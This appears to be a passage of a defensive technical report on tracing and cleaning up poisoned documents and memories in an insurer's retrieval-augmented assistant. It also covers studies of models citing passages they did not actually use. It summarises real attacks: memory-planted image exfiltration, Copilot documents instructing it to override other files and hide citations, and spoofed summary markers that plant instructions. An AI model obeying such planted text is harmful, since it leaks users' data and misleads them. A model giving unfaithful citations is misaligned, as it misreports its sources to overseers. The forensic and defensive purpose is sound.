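The employee also compares the sentence with the insurer's original, since none of these methods can distinguish a false rule from a true but unwelcome one. If the original contains the sentence too, either the policy offers the refund or someone altered the original before the upload.

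Finally, the insurer searches its log for the same sentence. Every match is an answer that the false rule may have influenced, even if someone has since deleted the policy. An attacker may have worded the rule differently in other policies, so the insurer should also compare the rest of the store with its originals.

This investigation could still fail if the promise came from a memory or an earlier message instead of a document. The judge would probably clear all 19 chunks, and the employee would then have to examine the assistant's memories. The RAGOrigin paper covers only single questions and leaves longer conversations to future work.

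### Tracing it from a file-level citation

Now suppose the insurer saved only the customer's question, the answer and a citation to the policy file, and OpenAI has deleted its record of the response. The missing log does little harm if the false policy is still in the store and the assistant always limits its search to the customer's own policy. The insurer can search that file directly, retrieve its 19 chunks and proceed as before.

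The investigation stalls if a colleague has replaced the file, for example by uploading fresh copies of all 10,000 policies in the third week. The file ID in the citation then no longer matches any file, and the store contains only the genuine rule, so the assistant answers correctly when the insurer asks the question again. All four methods need the original text, which is gone, so the insurer can't tell whether the policy was false or the model misread a true clause.

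It can also stall, leaving the false policy in place, if the assistant searched all the policies instead of only the customer's. The citation might then name a genuine policy when the false rule came from another, and the insurer would have to repeat the search among 190,000 chunks.

In an invented example, the service rewrites the customer's question in the first week as "second month cancellation refund", and the false chunk ranks 14th. In the sixth week, it rewrites the same question as "policy cancellation money back". The store has some 20,000 chunks about refunds with nearly identical wording, so their scores are close together, and the false chunk falls to 63rd. That puts it outside both the 20 chunks that the model receives and the 50 that a direct search can return.

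RAGForensics would examine the top 20 chunks, find all of them clean and stop, giving the insurer a false all-clear. RAGOrigin would also fail, because the first batch wouldn't reproduce the wrong answer and the method would have nothing to trace.

A change of ranker under the "auto" setting can also remove the false chunk from the search results, even if the insurer saved the rewritten query and repeats it exactly.

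Two tests in *Who Taught the Lie?* measured how well RAGOrigin handles changes, but neither repeated a search with a different query or ranker, which is the insurer's problem. In the first, users paraphrased the question the attacker had targeted, and RAGOrigin investigated the wrong answer using the same paraphrase that had produced it. In the second, the researchers added ten relevant texts per question between the wrong answer and the investigation, but kept the same ranker. RAGOrigin was at least 98 percent accurate in both tests.

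The insurer can still look for the false text in other ways. It can search with several rewordings of the question, or with the wording of the wrong answer, which the false rule should resemble more closely than genuine refund clauses do. It can also compare the stored policies with its clean originals. Any of these methods may find the false policy, but none can show that it was in the model's input when this customer asked. The insurer may therefore be able to repair the store without being able to explain the answer.

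### Rebuilding the index elsewhere

An operator that kept its original documents might reply that none of this matters much. It can build a new index on its own servers, where it can read every chunk, fix the ranker and repeat any search. With an open model, it could also run TRACE.

This reply works if the falsified document is among the files the operator kept. If someone altered the hosted copy, as in the insurer's case, an index built from clean originals won't contain the false rule. Before deleting anything, the insurer should build the investigative index from the text it downloads from the hosted store. Google's File Search has no documented way to download that text, so an operator using it would have only its originals.

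Even with the right text, the new index may return different chunks from the old one. But if the insurer limits each search to one policy and passes on all 19 chunks, any index with the same chunk boundaries will supply the same text. The chunks may be in a different order, which could affect the answer slightly, but they will still include the false rule.

A search across all the policies is much harder to reproduce. The rebuilt system would probably return different chunks if any of these differed from the original:

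- **Chunk boundaries.** A false sentence that was complete in two chunks might be cut in one of them, or share a chunk with other text that changes its embedding.
- **The embedding model.** The operator may not know which model the hosted store used, or the provider may have withdrawn it.
- **Query rewriting.** If the operator didn't save the rewritten queries, it has to guess them.
- **Ranking.** The provider's ranker may not be available outside its service, and the balance between meaning and keywords may be different.
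- **The collection.** Policies added or deleted since the wrong answer compete for the same 20 places.

A text written using CorruptRAG's method would probably rank high in the rebuilt index despite these differences, because the attack depends little on the embedding model. The insurer's false rule is harder to recover because it looks like any other refund clause. It may have reached the model only by narrowly outranking thousands of similar chunks.

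The insurer can measure how closely the rebuilt system matches the old one if it saved search results for at least some answers. It runs those queries on the new index and counts how many of the original 20 chunks come back. If 18 of 20 return on average, a search that misses the false rule is fairly good evidence that the rule wasn't in the original results. If only eight return, it is weak evidence. An insurer that saved no search results could still collect some from the hosted store before closing it, provided the ranker hasn't changed in the meantime.

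A rebuilt index is more reliable for testing whether a suspected chunk caused the wrong answer than for finding that chunk in the first place. Once the insurer has the false policy, it can put the false chunk into the model's input along with genuine ones and see whether the model promises a refund. This test doesn't require the old ranker, but the provider must still offer the model that wrote the original answer.

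## Tests of whether citations and search records show what an answer used

When the insurer's assistant promises a refund and cites the customer's policy, an employee may want to check whether the policy supports the promise, whether the answer depended on the policy, and whether the search record is complete and accurate. A cited policy can support an answer that didn't depend on it. If the model takes the false refund rule from a stored memory but cites the policy, which contains the same rule, the employee will look for the cause of the error in the policy instead of the memory.

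### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as correct if the cited document supports the statement, and as faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement.

Correctness is easier to check because the check requires only the answer and the source. Many citations still fail it. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that write research reports from web pages. With the strongest models, over 94 percent of links worked and over 80 percent of the linked pages were relevant, but factual accuracy was only 39 to 77 percent. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of products such as Perplexity and Copilot, found that the sources these products listed did not support large fractions of their statements. An assistant that reads one short policy has an easier task than these products,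 so its citations may well be better.

A citation can also match a rewritten version of the source but not the source itself. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested systems that shorten the retrieved passages before the model reads them. When the systems wrote summaries, 86 percent of citations had support in the summary but only 12 percent had support in the original passages. When they selected sentences without rewriting them, 43 to 49 percent had support in the original passages. An automatic judge produced these numbers and nobody calibrated it against human readers, so the size of the gap is uncertain. An employee who checks an answer against a stored summary of a policy could approve something that the policy itself contradicts.

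### Answering first and citing afterwards

A language model writes from left to right, so by the time it adds a citation at the end of a sentence, it has already written the claim. It can therefore answer from its training and then cite a passage that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The finished text looks the same whether or not the model used the passage, so they looked for a change to the input that would distinguish the two cases.

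Researchers tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents, on Natural Questions. The model received five passages per question and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different passage and asked again. A bare phrase is not evidence, so a model that cites what it used should ignore it. Command R+ cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time when the passage was a random document, 57 percent when it was relevant but hadn't been cited before, and 55 percent when the model had cited it for something else.

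The 57 percent is how often a planted phrase could attract a citation, in one model on one set of questions. Later papers, including *CUE-R* (2026) and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), repeat it as the share of citations that are unfaithful, which the experiment didn't measure and which could be much lower in untouched answers.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article was still in its input.

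They also added a control, the same input without the planted words, and calculated

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted).

For retrieved passages that the model hadn't cited before, the effect was 14.0 percentage points on Natural Questions, 9.1 and 14.8 on two other Wikipedia-based datasets, and 2.9 on a dataset of web texts.

The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The researchers chose these passages because the model cited them, so its citation rate without planting was 100 percent. After planting, the rate was 79 to 90 percent, which would look alarming without that comparison. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the targeted statement, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points.

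Differences in scoring explain part of the gap between the two studies. Wallat and colleagues counted only the 63 to 70 percent of new answers that repeated the copied phrase, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all new answers. Dividing by all new answers would lower Wallat and colleagues' figure from 57 percent to between 36 and 40 percent, still more than twice the 14.0 percent that Khan and Bhuyan found for the same kind of passage on Natural Questions. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in models, prompts and passages.

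Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. The test would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more. But the agents had learned to run their own searches, and the test gave them all five fixed passages instead.

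Khan and Bhuyan concede that a moved citation can be legitimate, because the altered passage does contain the planted words and the model was instructed to answer from the passages. The test also can't show where the answer came from, since the model may have learned about Heath Ledger from the article and then attached the wrong citation number. The test does show that a citation can follow matching words instead of the evidence, which is reason enough not to treat citations as a record of what the model used.

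An experiment supports this. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same questions with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which values changed whether the model cited the document. The decision to cite relied heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer wasn't among the strongest influences.

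Strengthening the components involved by 20 percent restored over 90 percent of missing citations and barely affected whether the answers were right. This suggests citing is at least partly separate from answering. But van Dort and Heuss didn't map the components that produce the answer, so they couldn't measure how much the two processes overlap. They also traced the mechanism in only one small model, with one document at a time. None of these faithfulness studies tested a leading model of late 2026, so an operator should test its own model before assuming any of these rates apply to it.

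### Removing a passage and measuring the change

A removal test checks dependence directly. The tester deletes a passage from the input, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. One way is to generate new answers and count how many still contain the claim. Another is to have software feed the original answer back to the model and read off the probability of each token, which gives

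drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the passage, Q),

where Q is the question, C is all the retrieved text and R is the original answer. A drop of zero means that the passage made no difference. With natural logarithms, a drop of 3 means that the answer became about 20 times less likely. To test one sentence of the answer, the software calculates the probability of that sentence alone, given everything before it.

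Removing every source in turn takes one run per source. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a cheaper way that removes many sources at once:

1. Divide the input into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw n random lists of ones and zeros, v = (v₁, …, v_d), where 1 keeps a source and 0 removes it.
3. For each list, calculate f(v), the probability of the original answer given only the sources kept.
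4. Convert each probability to log-odds, g(v) = log[f(v) ÷ (1 − f(v))].
5. Fit the line g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d by minimizing

Σ [g(v) − b − Σ wᵢvᵢ]² + λ Σ |wᵢ|.

The weight wᵢ is the score of source i. The λ term pushes most weights to zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 runs were enough for an input of 98 sentences. Across three datasets and two small open models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or outperformed methods that remove sources one at a time or use the model's attention, its gradients or text similarity.

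Unlike a correctness check, a removal test can find a passage that the model misread. If the policy allows refunds only in the first month and the model misses that limit, no text in the policy supports the answer, but deleting the clause would still change it. Removal tests can also expose poisoning. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted hostile instructions in the input, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time. The insurer's false rule is harder to detect because it is an ordinary clause that probably appears in two overlapping chunks.

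### Two copies of the same rule

Suppose chunks A and B both contain the false rule. In this invented example, the model promises the refund with probability 0.95 if it is given either chunk and 0.02 if it is given neither.

| Chunks kept | Probability of the promise | Log-odds | Log-odds on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 2.94 | 4.65 |
| A only | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.24 |
| B only | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.24 |
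| Neither | 0.02 | −3.89 | −2.18 |

Removing either A or B alone gives a drop of log 0.95 − log 0.95 = 0, so an investigator who tested one chunk at a time would conclude that neither affected the answer. Removing both gives a drop of log 0.95 − log 0.02 = 3.86, which means the promise becomes almost 48 times less likely.

The regression avoids the mistake because some of its random lists leave out both chunks. Without the λ term, the weight of A is the average log-odds with A minus the average without it:

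w_A = 2.94 − (2.94 − 3.89) ÷ 2 = 3.42.

B gets the same weight as A, so both chunks stand out. But the line fits badly because it adds the effects of A and B, even though either one alone is enough. With neither chunk, it predicts a probability of 0.10 instead of the actual 0.02.

More copies make the regression less dependable. With two copies, about eight of 32 random lists leave out both. With five copies, only one list on average leaves out all of them, and there is a 36 percent chance that none will.

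*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same failure in teams of AI agents. In a case where agents' work overlapped, removing one agent at a time gave a score of zero to an agent with a reference score of 3.0.

Published tests may understate the problem. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark whose makers found the evidence for each answer by masking parts of a page and filtered out ambiguous cases. The benchmark kept 68 percent of the questions whose fact appeared once but only 37 percent of those whose fact also appeared elsewhere, so a method could score well and still fail on repeated text.

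Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit, handle duplicates better. They average a passage's contribution over every possible order of adding the passages. In the example, A and B would each get 0.465, half of the total increase in probability. But the method needs a result for every combination of passages, and 19 passages have 524,288 combinations. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is feasible only for a few documents.

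The insurer can more simply remove two neighboring chunks at a time, starting with chunks 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, and so on. OpenAI's default chunking puts each part of a policy in at most two neighboring chunks, so if the false rule occurs only once in the policy, one of these 18 tests would remove every complete copy of it.

### What an operator can run on a hosted tool

The insurer can check a citation's correctness with only the answer and the cited passage, so any hosted tool that returns the passage's text allows this check. The insurer can also run a planting test by adding a phrase to one file in a test copy of the store and checking whether the citation changes. This would show how easily wording affects the model's citations, but not whether a particular past citation was faithful.

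Removal tests are harder because the rest of the input has to stay the same. OpenAI's hosted search can't exclude an individual chunk, and the model may rewrite the question differently on each run and receive different passages. The insurer could store each section of a policy as a separate file and delete one at a time from the test copy. But if the search returned other text in its place, the results would show little about the deleted section's effect.

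It is better to send the logged chunks in an ordinary request without the search tool, because the insurer then controls exactly which passages the model receives. The insurer would also have to do this to use RAGCharacter.

ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed answer under each altered input. An interface that returns probabilities only for newly generated text isn't enough, because the model may write something different once a passage is removed. The insurer can instead run each input several times and count how many answers contain the promise. Ten runs of each input are enough to show a large change, but the insurer would need about 60 to reliably detect a fall from 90 to 70 percent.

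A version of ContextCite based on counting would take 320 calls, with ten runs for each of 32 random lists. Each call would contain about half of the 15,200 retrieved tokens, so the calls would use 2.4 million input tokens in all. The insurer would also have to adjust the formula, because the log-odds are infinite when all ten runs agree. Fitting the line to the observed rates avoids this problem. For a single disputed answer, removing neighboring pairs would usually take fewer calls. It would need 190, with ten runs for each set, including the full one.

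An open model could supply the missing probabilities, but *AttriBoT* (2024) found that using a smaller model in place of the original makes the scores less faithful to the original's behavior.

### Proving that a search ran as claimed

All these tests start from the provider's record of what the search returned. A provider could search an outdated copy of the collection or cut the search short to save money, and the insurer's log would still look normal.

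Cryptography can partly solve this problem. First, the provider commits to the collection by publishing a short code that fixes its contents, commonly the root of a Merkle tree. To calculate the root, software hashes every chunk, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains. Changing a single character in any chunk changes the root. To show that a chunk belongs to the collection, the provider supplies the neighboring hashes on the path from that chunk to the root. For the insurer's 190,000 chunks, that is 18 hashes, or 576 bytes at 32 bytes each.

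Proving that a chunk is in the collection doesn't prove that the search should have returned it. For that, the provider needs a zero-knowledge proof, a short piece of data showing that a computation ran correctly without revealing its private inputs. In *V3DB*, Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a system that produces these proofs for an index that sorts embeddings into groups. The service publishes a commitment to each version of the collection and answers questions as usual. If a customer disputes a result, the service proves that it measured the distance to every group, chose the nearest groups, scored their contents and returned the best k items.

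*Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) does the same for HNSW, a widely used index in which the search moves through a network of linked embeddings toward the closest ones. HNSW is more accurate, but its searches are harder to prove because each step depends on the one before. Atlas fixes the number of steps in advance and does the work that depends on the collection's size only once, during preparation.

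| System | Embeddings in the index | Numbers per embedding | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3DB | Up to 8,192 | 128 | 0.79 s | 144 kB | 8 ms |
| V3DB | Up to 65,536 | 256 | 24.2 s | 249 kB | 11 ms |
| Atlas | 1 million | 128 | 0.80 s | 16.5 kB | 40 ms |
| Atlas | 100 million | 128 | 1.98 s | 16.5 kB | 70 ms |
| Atlas | 1 million | 960 | 36.7 s | 75.5 kB | 1.94 s |

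The two teams used different machines and settings, so the rows for one system can't be compared directly with the rows for the other. Both used powerful servers, and V3DB's larger test used 447 GiB of memory. The length of the embeddings affects Atlas far more than the size of the collection does. In a complete RAG system with ordinary text embeddings, Atlas took 13.3 seconds per question. Shortening the embeddings to 128 numbers cut this to 4.3 seconds but lowered answer quality by 3.5 to 6.1 points on a 100-point scale.

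These times are too long for a customer waiting in a chat, but the customer can get the answer before the proof is finished. At 13.3 seconds each, proofs for 1,000 questions a day would take a server under four hours. Proving only disputed answers, as V3DB does, would take very little server time.

V3DB's proof would show that the service followed its search procedure exactly, even when the procedure missed the best match. On a standard collection of a million image descriptors, that procedure ranked the true nearest item first for only 50 percent of queries. With the settings in the table, Atlas finds the true nearest item more than 90 percent of the time.

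The proofs also don't cover several parts of the insurer's case. A commitment fixes the collection's contents but doesn't verify them, so if the false policy was already in the store, the provider would commit to it along with the rest. Atlas doesn't prove that the provider built the index properly, and a badly built network could leave some chunks unreachable. Both systems take the embedding of the question as given, so neither would detect a faulty rewrite of the customer's words. Neither includes a filter by policy number or a later reranking step. Qiu and colleagues also leave the application to establish which commitment is current, and their system can't force a provider to produce a proof.

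The insurer may not need zero-knowledge proofs, since it already owns the documents. If the provider disclosed the embeddings, settings and index, the insurer could repeat the search and compare the results. The proofs are more useful when the provider wants to keep its index secret, or when the person checking, such as a customer disputing an answer, mustn't see the collection because it also contains other people's policies.

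Without the provider's help, the insurer can at least record a hash of the extracted text of each of the 10,000 policies every week. The hashes would take up only 320 kB a week and would show in which week a policy changed, but not which version the search used for a particular answer.

A proof of the search also doesn't show that the provider's software passed the results to the model. Other proof systems can show that a committed model produced a particular output, and Avramov and colleagues propose combining them with Atlas. The insurer would then know exactly which input led to the refund promise. It would still have to remove some of the 19 chunks and see whether the promise disappeared to find out which ones mattered.

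## Poisoned entries in deployed products and what deleting them removes

Once the insurer has traced the refund promise to a false policy, it has to remove that policy from every place where the assistant might retrieve it again. Four reports on commercial products show how false entries get in and how hard they can be to notice. In three, researchers planted the entry themselves to demonstrate a weakness. The fourth describes real businesses trying to influence other people's assistants.

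### Demonstrations by researchers

*Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* (2024), a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on the blog Embrace The Red, demonstrates one such attack. When a user asked ChatGPT to read a web page containing an attacker's instructions, ChatGPT saved a memory telling it to put an image in every later reply. The image's address pointed to the attacker's server and included whatever the user had just typed, so displaying the image sent that text to the attacker. The image could be invisible, and the leak continued in every new conversation because ChatGPT carried its memories over.

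The user could find and delete the entry in ChatGPT's memory settings but had little reason to look there. Rehberger reported in May 2024 that false memories could be planted, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. After he demonstrated the data theft in June, OpenAI blocked it in a September update to the Mac app, but web pages could still plant memories. OpenAI has since redesigned ChatGPT's memory, so the post may no longer describe how it behaves.

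In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) attacked Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answers questions from a company's shared files. In their scenario, a saleswoman saves a false sales report in a shared folder. When the report contained no added instructions, Copilot presented the false and real figures side by side, with links to both reports, which would probably have made a reader suspicious. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the report "trumps all other documents", Copilot gave only the false figures. Adding a request not to cite the report "for privacy reasons" also removed the link to it.

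The researchers also measured how long changes to documents took to affect Copilot's answers. A new false report took 74 to 406 seconds, depending on how many documents covered the topic. After they deleted the report, Copilot continued to use it for about 42 seconds and cited it with a link to a missing page. When they removed the false figures but kept the document, the delay was 74 seconds. The delays for genuine documents were longer, at 164 and 183 seconds.

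People may use a false answer before anyone deletes its source, which matters much more than a delay of three minutes. If a colleague copies the figures into a new report, Copilot can later retrieve that report, and the attacker can delete the original to avoid being caught. The same could happen at the insurer if an employee pastes the assistant's refund terms into a guide for the call center.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, planted a memory in a travel assistant built on Amazon Bedrock Agents (*When AI Remembers Too Much*, 2025). At the end of each session, this service has a model summarize the conversation, then adds the summary to the assistant's instructions in later sessions. The attacker's web page imitated the markers that separate the conversation from the summarizing model's instructions, so the model treated the attacker's text as part of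 its instructions and saved it under an invented heading, "validation goal".

The user saw a normal answer about the page because the hidden text targeted only the summary. Several days later the user booked a trip, and the assistant completed the booking while sending the booking details to the attacker's server. An operator could have found the attack in Amazon's logs, which can record every input and output of the model, or in its traces, which show tool calls and the use of memory. Unit 42 doesn't describe how to clean up afterwards. Developers can keep these memories for up to 365 days, so a planted instruction could remain active that long.

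Amazon replied that its built-in protections stop this attack, and Unit 42, whose parent company sells similar protection, agrees. The researchers had left those protections off, so their test is weak evidence about a well-configured assistant. But a filter for hidden instructions might not catch the insurer's false refund rule, because the rule is an ordinary statement. The default summary template also includes an instruction never to forget any detail of the conversation, which makes a false rule more likely to enter memory even without hidden instructions.

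### Attempts found in use

Microsoft (2026) found businesses planting memories in AI assistants to advertise themselves. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links in email traffic that open an assistant with a request already filled in. They identified 50 different requests, from 31 companies, meant to change what the assistant remembered. The companies had put these links behind "Summarize with AI" and share buttons on their websites. Clicking one sent the assistant a request to summarize the page and to remember the site as, for example, a trusted source for citations. The most aggressive requests added a complete sales pitch.

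All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software such as CiteMET makes these buttons easy to add to a website. An insurer's own assistant could have the same weakness if it accepts a pre-filled question in a link.

Microsoft's researchers found the links by analyzing web addresses, and Microsoft doesn't report that any user noticed a biased recommendation. It advises security teams to look for words such as "remember" and "trusted source" in the addresses. Users can see the full address by hovering over the button, and in Microsoft 365 Copilot they can review and delete individual memories. A company's security team can search emails, Teams messages and recorded clicks, but Microsoft's sample searches reach back at most 30 days, so they would miss older clicks even if the resulting memories were still active. They would also show who clicked, but not what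 the assistant saved.

The report is good evidence that businesses try to plant memories, but weak evidence that they succeed. Microsoft doesn't say how many users clicked or how many assistants saved the text. It notes that results varied between assistants and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviors previously reported in Copilot. The report's most alarming example is a hypothetical finance chief who commits millions to a recommended supplier.

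None of the four reports describes a criminal attack on a company's document store. Such attacks may be rare, but they may also go unnoticed, since the victims in the reported cases would have seen little or nothing unusual. *Hidden in Memory*, a 2026 paper on delayed attacks, reports that a planted memory can stay inactive for a while and influence several later conversations. The insurer should therefore plan for attacks that are discovered weeks after they happen.

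### What each deletion removes

OpenAI offers two ways to delete a document from a hosted store. *Delete vector store file* removes the document from one store but leaves the uploaded file, which someone could add to a store again. *Delete file* deletes the uploaded file and removes it from every store. If the insurer has separate stores for its website and its call center, using *Delete vector store file* on one leaves the false policy active in the other.

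Neither command guarantees an immediate effect on searches. OpenAI warns that results may include text from a removed file "for a short period" but doesn't say how long. The Copilot measurements suggest a delay of minutes, though they were made two years ago on another company's product. If the assistant repeats the false rule a minute after the deletion, the insurer should wait and ask again before looking for a second copy.

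Data that no longer appears in searches can remain on the provider's servers. According to OpenAI's data guide, objects in hosted stores leave its servers 30 days after the operator deletes them. The insurer's employees may also use ChatGPT alongside the company's own assistant, and ChatGPT lets users save files to a Library. OpenAI's backups may keep a deleted Library file for up to 30 more days, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

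An investigator can't use these leftover copies. OpenAI Support can't restore a deleted chat, and a company can't fetch a deleted Library file through OpenAI's interface for compliance checks. OpenAI may therefore hold text that the insurer has deleted and can't read for up to a month, or longer.

#### Conversations

Deleting a conversation through OpenAI's API doesn't delete its messages and tool results, according to OpenAI's *Delete a conversation*. In *Delete a conversation does not delete its items*, on OpenAI's forum, a developer called artin objected that the operator then has to remove every item separately. The insurer should delete the items first and the conversation last, because it may not be able to list the items once the conversation is gone.

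#### Memories and summaries

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* gives the most detailed instructions for removing a remembered fact. A memory may remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, and deleting the memory leaves the fact in old chats. The user may have to check the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, Library files, and connected apps such as Gmail. Selecting "Don't mention this again" affects later replies but deletes none of these sources. ChatGPT can list the sources that shaped a reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

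It is safer to remove the false policy first, then the messages that repeat it, and the memories last. If an employee deletes a false memory while the conversation it came from is still active, the insurer's assistant could recreate it. Similarly, if a user turns ChatGPT's memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain.

If the insurer has run a "dreaming" session to merge memories in Anthropic's memory stores, the new store may contain its own copy of the false memory. Archiving a store makes it read-only and prevents new sessions from using it, but nobody can detach it from a session that is already running, so the insurer would have to end those sessions too. Deleting a store removes all its memories and their earlier versions, so an investigator should copy what matters first.

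### An entry planted on day 0 and found on day 45

Suppose someone uploads the false policy on day 0. On day 3, the customer asks about a refund, the assistant promises one, and the system saves a memory about it. The customer complains in the sixth week, and the insurer finds the false policy on day 45. The table shows what would be left of each record at that point if the insurer had used the service in question and deleted nothing before then.

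| Record | How long the provider keeps it | On day 45 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: uploaded file | Until deleted | Stored, but probably not downloadable |
| OpenAI: text in the hosted store | Until deleted | Readable |
| OpenAI: stored response | At least 30 days by default | Possibly gone since day 33 |
| OpenAI: abuse-monitoring log | Usually up to 30 days | Probably gone since day 33 |
| OpenAI: messages in a stored conversation | Until deleted | Readable with the conversation's ID |
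| Google: uploaded file | 48 hours | Gone since day 2 |
| Google: indexed text and embeddings | Until deleted or the embedding model is retired | Searchable, with no documented way to read the text |
| Anthropic: memory and its recent versions | As long as the memory exists | Readable |
| Anthropic: session transcript | Until deleted | Readable |
| AWS: raw conversation events | 1 to 365 days, as the operator chooses | Gone if the period was under 42 days |

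The false policy is unlikely to have expired by then, but the record of the answer is much more likely to be gone. If the operator stored the response on its own, OpenAI guaranteed to keep it for at least 30 days, a period that ended 12 days before the discovery. The response may still exist, so the insurer should try to fetch it. The abuse-monitoring log wouldn't help even if it had survived, because OpenAI keeps it for its own enforcement and documents no way for customers to read it.

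The loss is greater if the false text reached many customers. At 1,000 questions a day, the assistant would have given 45,000 answers by day 45, and the 15,000 from the first 15 days might be gone. Another 1,000 could be lost with each further day of investigation. An insurer that has saved its response IDs should first download the remaining responses.

Under Anthropic's terms, deleting a memory before investigating it can remove the older versions an investigator needs. Anthropic keeps each version of a memory for 30 days after the agent or operator wrote it, and always keeps the recent versions of a memory that still exists. On day 45, the version from day 3 is 42 days old, so Anthropic has to keep it only if it counts as recent and the memory still exists. If an employee deletes the memory, Anthropic no longer has to keep that version and may remove it at once. The deletion adds a new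 entry to the version history, but the insurer shouldn't count on that entry to contain the old text.

Overwriting the memory with the correct refund terms is safer than deleting it, because the memory still exists and Anthropic keeps its recent versions. But Anthropic doesn't say how many it keeps, and it might drop the false version if an agent updates the same file every day. The dependable solution is to export the versions before changing anything.

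The evidence could also disappear before anyone suspects a problem. If an agent deleted the memory on day 20 while tidying its files, the version from day 3 would be safe from deletion only until day 33. The session transcript would then be the best remaining record of what the agent wrote.

#### What the insurer should have kept

With the following records of its own, the insurer could reconstruct the incident under any of these providers' terms:

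- a clean original of every policy, stored where the people and software that upload policies can't change it;
- a log of uploads, with the time, the person or API key responsible, and a hash of the file;
- every answer, with its ID and as much of the search record as the provider returns;
- the changes to each customer's memories, exported every week, well within Anthropic's 30 days.

How long to keep logs depends on how late an error might surface. A 60-day log would have been enough here, but a customer with a one-year policy might not try to cancel until near the end of it. Text is cheap to store, but keeping customers' conversations for longer creates a privacy risk.

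#### The first hours after the discovery

Hasty deletion can destroy evidence on OpenAI's platform as well as in Anthropic's memories. The insurer can instead add a search filter that excludes the poisoned file by name, and upload the genuine policy under a different name. The assistant should then stop retrieving the false text, while the evidence stays in place.

A more thorough approach is to load all 10,000 clean policies into a new store and connect the assistant to it. OpenAI accepts up to 500 files in a batch, so this takes 20 requests. Uploading the policies one by one would take at least 33 minutes under the limit of 300 requests a minute. This approach keeps the old store available for investigation, and the assistant doesn't depend on how quickly OpenAI's index processes a deletion. But a new store can be slow to return results, as the developer with the 1,200-page document found,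 so the insurer has to test it before reopening the assistant.

The insurer should also check whether the old store has an expiration policy. When a store expires, OpenAI deletes the indexed copies in it, so an operator that set an expiration policy to save money could lose the evidence without deleting anything itself.

### A repair check

After removing the false rule, the insurer can check the stored documents, the assistant's answers and the memories. Each check can miss something that another might find.

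#### Comparing file hashes

The insurer can again load its clean originals into a second store. It then calculates a hash of each policy's extracted text in both stores and compares the two lists by policy number. If the repair is complete, all 10,000 hashes match and there are no extra files. Each mismatch identifies one document for an employee to read.

This catches even a single changed character anywhere in the collection, including in false rules that no customer has asked about yet. But matching hashes show only that two texts are the same, so the method misses a false rule if the attacker made the same change to the insurer's original. It can also raise false alarms if OpenAI changed its text extraction between the two uploads, which the insurer can test by uploading a few unaffected policies again.

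Even if the text matches, the search index may briefly contain chunks from a file the insurer has already removed. Google's File Search doesn't allow this comparison, so the insurer's best option there is to build a new store from files it hashed before uploading.

#### Repeating test questions

The insurer can use test questions to check the whole system, including parts it can't inspect. The questions should include the customer's original question, several rewordings of it, and one that uses the words of the false rule.

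The insurer should first run the set with the false policy still in place, for example on the old store. If a question didn't produce the false promise before the repair, its absence afterwards proves nothing. Next, the insurer runs each useful question n times on the repaired system. If the promise never appears, and the runs are independent, the highest rate at which it could still occur, with 95 percent confidence, is

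1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Sixty clean answers to that question are compatible with a false-promise rate of up to 4.9 percent, and 300 clean answers with a rate of up to 1.0 percent, or one in every 100 answers.

An answer that doesn't mention a refund could also mean the search failed, as 12 of 50 searches did in the developer's test described earlier. The insurer should count a run as a pass only if the assistant gives the correct refund terms and the search record contains the genuine clause. It should repeat the test an hour later and again the next day, in case the first results came from an index that was still changing.

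The biggest limitation is that a test account has no customer memories, so the assistant may answer an employee correctly 300 times and still promise the refund to the customer whose memories contain the false rule. To detect this, the insurer has to run the questions with a copy of that customer's memories. The bound also applies only to the wordings tested, so the tests could miss an instruction that takes effect only when someone mentions a particular insurance product, for example.

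#### Searching for derived memories

The insurer can start with the customers whose logged searches returned the false chunk. If each search covered only the customer's own policy, there may be only one such customer. An employee can then read every memory the system has written or changed for these customers since day 0.

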